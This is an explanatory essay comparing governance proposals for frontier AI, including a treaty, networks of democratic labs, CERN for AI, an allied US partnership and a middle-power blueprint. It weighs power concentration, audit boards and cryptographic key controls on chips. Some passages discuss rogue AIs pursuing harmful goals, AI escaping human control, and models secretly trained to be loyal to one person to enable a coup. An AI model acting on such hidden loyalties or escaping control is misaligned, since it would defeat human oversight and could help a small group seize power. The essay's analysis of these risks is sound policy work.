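Finke ultimately recommends a different option, a five-year treaty during which a new organisation would work out what counts as safe enough. If the members couldn't agree by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The notice is that short because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and members would want time to respond if an outsider started catching up.

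### Several: Bengio's network of democratic labs

Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies. Their only mission would be to protect people from rogue AIs, meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals, whether their own or those of a malicious user. Bengio doesn't give a number, but wants the work to take place in more than "just one or a handful of countries". He gives four reasons:

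- **Politics.** If one country's democracy collapses, the others still have AI of similar power.
- **Research.** Independent groups try different approaches, and can build on each other's results if they share them.
- **Loss of control.** If one laboratory produces a rogue AI, it will face several others at least as capable, instead of becoming the most powerful system on the planet.
- **Independence.** Laboratories that answer to no single government or company are less likely to fall together under one authority, or to chase profit or military advantage.

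Some invented figures illustrate the political argument. Suppose each of five democracies has a 10% chance of becoming a dictatorship in the next 30 years, independently of the others. With a single laboratory in one of them, there is a 10% chance that a dictator ends up with the world's best AI. With a laboratory in each, there is a 41% chance that at least one comes under a dictator's control, but less than a 1% chance that most of them do. The network therefore makes it more likely that a dictator captures a laboratory, but much less likely that dictatorships control most of the laboratories. Anyone who thinks that one captured laboratory could do irreparable harm by itself should prefer the single laboratory.

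The plan's weak point is security. The laboratories would have to share their most important discoveries to stay equally capable, so a spy who got into the least secure one would get them all. Bengio would keep the research secret from outsiders and have an umbrella organisation set common safety standards. That would improve the least secure laboratory, but spies would still have more places to steal from than if there were only one.

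Sharing methods could also spread the flaw that lets one AI go wrong to the AIs that are supposed to stop it. The laboratories could perhaps share their defences and test results but keep different training methods. Equally capable AIs may still not be enough for defence, since releasing a new virus takes much less effort than vaccinating everyone against it.

The laboratories' independence would also be hard to protect. Bengio wants governments to provide most of the money and national security agencies to work closely with the laboratories, which would give both groups a lot of influence. To limit that influence, he proposes that the democracies negotiate the funding together and agree on what the laboratories may not do. That should help the laboratories resist pressure from one government, but not if most of the governments want the same thing.

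### One research hub with up to five computing hubs

*CERN for AI*, a proposal from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, calls for a single hub for researchers and one to five separate computing hubs, with a budget of €35 billion over three years. The European Union would lead the project, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) argues for putting the researchers in one place because European AI projects have lacked concentrated talent, as well as money and computing power. A team in one place can also exchange ideas quickly and protect sensitive work more easily. Computers gain less from being together, and it may be easier to find enough electricity for several medium-sized data centres than for a huge one.

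This design has up to six buildings but only one research hub, which would be the hardest part to replace. Some programmes would work openly with universities and companies, so part of the knowledge would survive elsewhere if the hub were lost. The most sensitive work would stay in-house, however, and the purpose of a second research hub would be to back up that work.

Some European scientists worry more that politicians will spread the money too thinly. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the computer scientists Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens want a single European centre and warn against diluting the idea. They argue that computers in different countries aren't enough without a place that brings the people together. Political bargaining does spread facilities across countries, as it did when Japan gave up hosting the ITER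 reactor in return for facilities of its own. According to the Centre for Future Generations, an existing EU scheme for AI in science, RAISE, could become the research hub if the EU designs it properly.

### An allied project on American soil

Belfield suggests that the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies develop frontier AI together. They would start by training one frontier model as a pilot. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster of computers for each new generation of models and gradually bring the remaining private and national projects into the partnership. Outside projects would remain legal, but chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else.

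Belfield compares this plan with leaving frontier AI to private companies and with a purely American government project. The scores are his own judgement, from first to third place:

| Quality | Private companies | One government | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Secure | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safe | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Avoids a race | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Peaceful | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
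| Hard to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasible | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

The partnership comes first in five of the seven rows, but the table doesn't weight the rows by importance. Someone who thinks theft is the greatest danger would choose the government project, and a plan that comes last for feasibility may never be carried out, whatever its other strengths.

Belfield considered spreading the computers over several countries and saw more drawbacks than benefits. Training would be slower and more expensive (in one experiment with a small model, it took about twice as long), and security would be harder. Outsiders would also find it harder to verify that nobody was running a secret project. So the training clusters would all be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. Several licensed organisations in member countries might then receive finished models and run them for local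 customers, which would mean more copies to guard.

The allies would pay for a project they didn't control. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions and consult the allies, because it would be unwilling to let them outvote it. They would be in much the same position as France's partners in the Eurodif uranium plant. But Belfield argues that they could still influence the project by objecting, or by leaving and taking resources it needed, such as Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips.

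An ally's threat to leave is strongest at the beginning. Once the United States had a working cluster and a trained model on its own territory, an ally that left could slow the next generation but couldn't take back the chips or the model already there. The allies would do well to settle their rights before the first large cluster opens.

### One more: a partnership of middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, including Bengio and Hoos, November 2025) proposes adding a frontier developer instead of merging the existing ones. It would be a joint project of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent and computing but too little to reach the frontier alone. The United States and China would not be members.

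Abecassis and colleagues say these countries must otherwise rely on American or Chinese AI or do without it. If they rely on it, the supplier can raise the price, copy their data or cut them off. If they do without it, their economies and armed forces fall behind. The researchers argue that freely downloadable models are only a temporary way out, because governments will probably stop companies from releasing the most dangerous ones.

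Their plan calls for "a few core facilities", fewer than the number of member countries, because researchers do better with enough colleagues around them and large concentrations of computers still have some advantage over scattered ones. Training a model also costs the same however many people later use it, so ten countries can share one model for far less than ten models would cost. The plan projects that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion by 2028 and a leading cluster about $21 billion, though its authors warn that such figures are unreliable.

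It is doubtful that the partnership could reach the frontier. According to the plan, the United States had about 14 times as much AI computing power as the rest of the G7 combined in October 2025. Abecassis and colleagues count on more European data centres, better methods and researchers returning home. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people from those countries who now work in California, so it measures how many researchers might move but is a poor guide to how many would. The partnership would also depend on American chips, even though the plan aims for independence.

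The safety objection is that another frontier developer adds another site to guard and, in most race models, more pressure to hurry. Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership needn't lead the field to be useful. It could specialise in reliable AI, and if the best researchers prefer a responsible employer, competition for them could make other developers more careful. This is possible, but salaries and access to the best computers also attract researchers, and the richest companies can offer more of both.

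Two years earlier, Bengio had wanted to forbid his network of laboratories from seeking economic or military dominance. The newer plan is meant to strengthen its members' economies and militaries. Rivals may not be able to tell whether the members want to dominate or only to avoid falling behind.

The plan does offer redundancy that a third or fourth American company can't. If the American government seized its companies' models or banned foreigners from using them, a frontier developer under different laws would still be operating. A CERN for AI that reached the frontier would provide the same redundancy under European control.

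| Proposal | Organisations developing frontier AI | Main facilities | Who makes the major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's ban | None for superintelligence | None for superintelligence | Governments that enforce the treaty |
| MAGIC | One in the world | One, or fewer than ten as a fallback | Treaty members |
| Bengio's network | Several | At least one in each of several democracies | The laboratories, under common rules |
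| CERN for AI | One more than now | One research hub and one to five computing hubs | A board of member states |
| Belfield's partnership | Eventually one in the West | Clusters in the United States | The American government, after consulting others |
| The 2025 blueprint | One more than now | A few | Managers whom member states oversee |

### How could a single project concentrate power?

Forethought describes three ways that merging the Western projects would concentrate power. First, it would remove competitors. The remaining project would have more computing power and staff than any company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the skill or motive to expose wrongdoing. Customers who suspected that its AI favoured its developers could no longer switch to another company's.

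Merging would also reduce everyone else's access to advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell good models soon and at reasonable prices, while a monopoly can keep its best model for itself. The gap in access between people inside the project and everyone else would then grow, and it could eventually matter a great deal if AI does most of the work in science, business and defence.

Finally, the project would be closer to the government. A president has limited time, and so can supervise one project much more closely than five. This might improve oversight, but it would also make the government and the project less able to check each other.

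In the worst case, a small group could use the project to take permanent control of the country. A traditional coup needs soldiers and officials who will obey illegal orders. Very capable AI could do some of their work, and its developers might secretly train it to be loyal to a particular person. Researchers at a rival company might find this loyalty when they tested the model. Without rival companies, few people outside the project would know how to look for it.

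The danger remains with several projects, because one company could pull so far ahead that the others no longer matter, particularly if AI starts improving itself. Forethought suggests making the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing. Belfield adds that power over frontier AI is already concentrated, so his partnership would take the West "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". That is a smaller change than merging a hundred companies, but it would still remove every rival that could object.

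These arguments concern organisations and governments rather than buildings, so Bengio's plan offers the most protection of those with several laboratories. Its laboratories would be independent organisations in different countries.

### Is a catastrophe more likely than a coup?

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought tentatively conclude that centralising Western AI development is probably bad on balance, because of the danger from concentrated power. They say they are very uncertain about this, but are more confident that nobody else should be sure centralising would be good.

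One reply is that losing control of AI, or letting terrorists get hold of it, would be even worse than a dictatorship, so a merger might be worth the political risk if it made those catastrophes much less likely. Hadshar and Davidson accept that this could change their answer, but say they haven't modelled it.

The disagreement depends on how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Suppose a merger would reduce that risk by a fifth, and that a catastrophe and a permanent dictatorship are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% would expect the merger to cut it by 2 percentage points, so the merger is worthwhile only if it adds less than 2 points to the risk of dictatorship. Someone who puts the risk at 50% would accept up to 10 points. Hadshar and Davidson think the risk from AI that escapes human control is below 10%, which helps to explain their verdict.

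They also doubt that a merger would reduce the risk by anywhere near a fifth, because of how China might respond. If they are right, even someone very worried about catastrophe would gain little from merging. The reply is therefore strongest for someone who believes that the danger is high and that one project would handle it much better than several well-regulated ones.

They list other ways they could be wrong. Strong security might be achievable for one project but not for several. Governments might fail to regulate competing companies, and China might be too short of chips to speed up. There might also be a way to reliably limit a single project's power, though they hadn't seen a convincing design. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the difference between one project and several.

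A merger might also be unavoidable, in which case the only useful work would be designing it well. Supporters of this view say frontier AI will become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought replies that two developers can split the market and both make money if the revenue from a frontier model is more than twice the cost of training it. Governments can also get involved without a merger, for example through defence contracts.

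### Can a single project discard its safeguards?

Most plans for a single project include rules to keep it honest. Forethought objects that these rules would only be policies. A company that stops serving its customers loses them to a rival, but a project without rivals could drop a rule and carry on. Each proposed safeguard therefore needs someone who can still enforce it after the project becomes powerful.

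Outside audit is the most common suggestion, and the CERN for AI plan by Petropoulos and colleagues has one of the more detailed versions. It would create two boards of independent experts outside the executive director's control. One would check whether the project was keeping to its mission and publish parts of its findings. The other would audit the safety rules and advise on which models to scale up or release.

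Both boards would report to a third board of politicians from the member states. This third board would choose the first members of the other two and approve later ones, and no outside body would formally oversee it. The auditors could therefore expose a reckless director, but if the politicians wanted to misuse the AI, the auditors could mostly just advise against it. Publishing some findings gives voters and journalists a chance to react. Auditors also need experts who understand frontier models, and these may be hard to hire if everyone with recent experience works for the project.

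Petropoulos and colleagues also propose agreeing on some checks in advance. If models passed certain levels of ability, the project would automatically need extra oversight, stricter vetting or new bodies. Deciding this early is sensible because people are more willing to limit a power they don't yet have. But the board of politicians that approves the plan could presumably change it, so the plan would bind them only as long as breaking it would embarrass them.

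Splitting authority goes further than an audit because it lets people stop the project as well as criticise it. In the CERN for AI plan, a country's votes would depend partly on how much it paid, and major decisions would need more than a simple majority. No single country could then make one alone, although a few large contributors might be able to together.

A stronger version uses hardware to divide control. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key. Finke mentions a similar idea, in which countries hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. A government could ignore an auditor's report, but to get around a missing key it would have to replace or break into a very large number of chips while the other countries watched.

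Chips with these features still need years of development, and Finke assumes in the main analysis that countries won't have them. A key that controls training wouldn't stop someone from misusing a model that is already trained, and that misuse would be enough for a coup. If every party must approve, any one of them can block safe and useful work for political reasons. The rule could instead require any four of five keys, just as Shamir's method recovers a secret from some of its pieces. That would reduce the problem, but four governments could then agree to ignore the fifth.

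Rival teams inside one site are the weakest protection against misuse. They can be very good at finding scientific errors, which is why the CERN for AI plan gives its programme directors a lot of freedom. But the executive director would have the final say and could appoint and dismiss the rest of the leadership. A team that discovered a secret loyalty in the main model would have to report it to people who might have put it there. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which Petropoulos and colleagues also want, would make it safer to tell someone outside the site.

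Forethought suggests limiting a central project to basic training and safety tests, and requiring it to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would give outsiders more lasting power, because the companies would have their own experts and a commercial reason to complain if the project withheld or tampered with a model. The project could still cut them off, but it would be hard to do so quietly.

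The other arrangement keeps several developers and gives a central body the power to approve or refuse the training of significantly more capable models. The developers could still examine each other's systems, and none could get far ahead of the others without permission. Anyone who captured the central body could block the developers' next models or favour one company, but wouldn't have a frontier model of their own.
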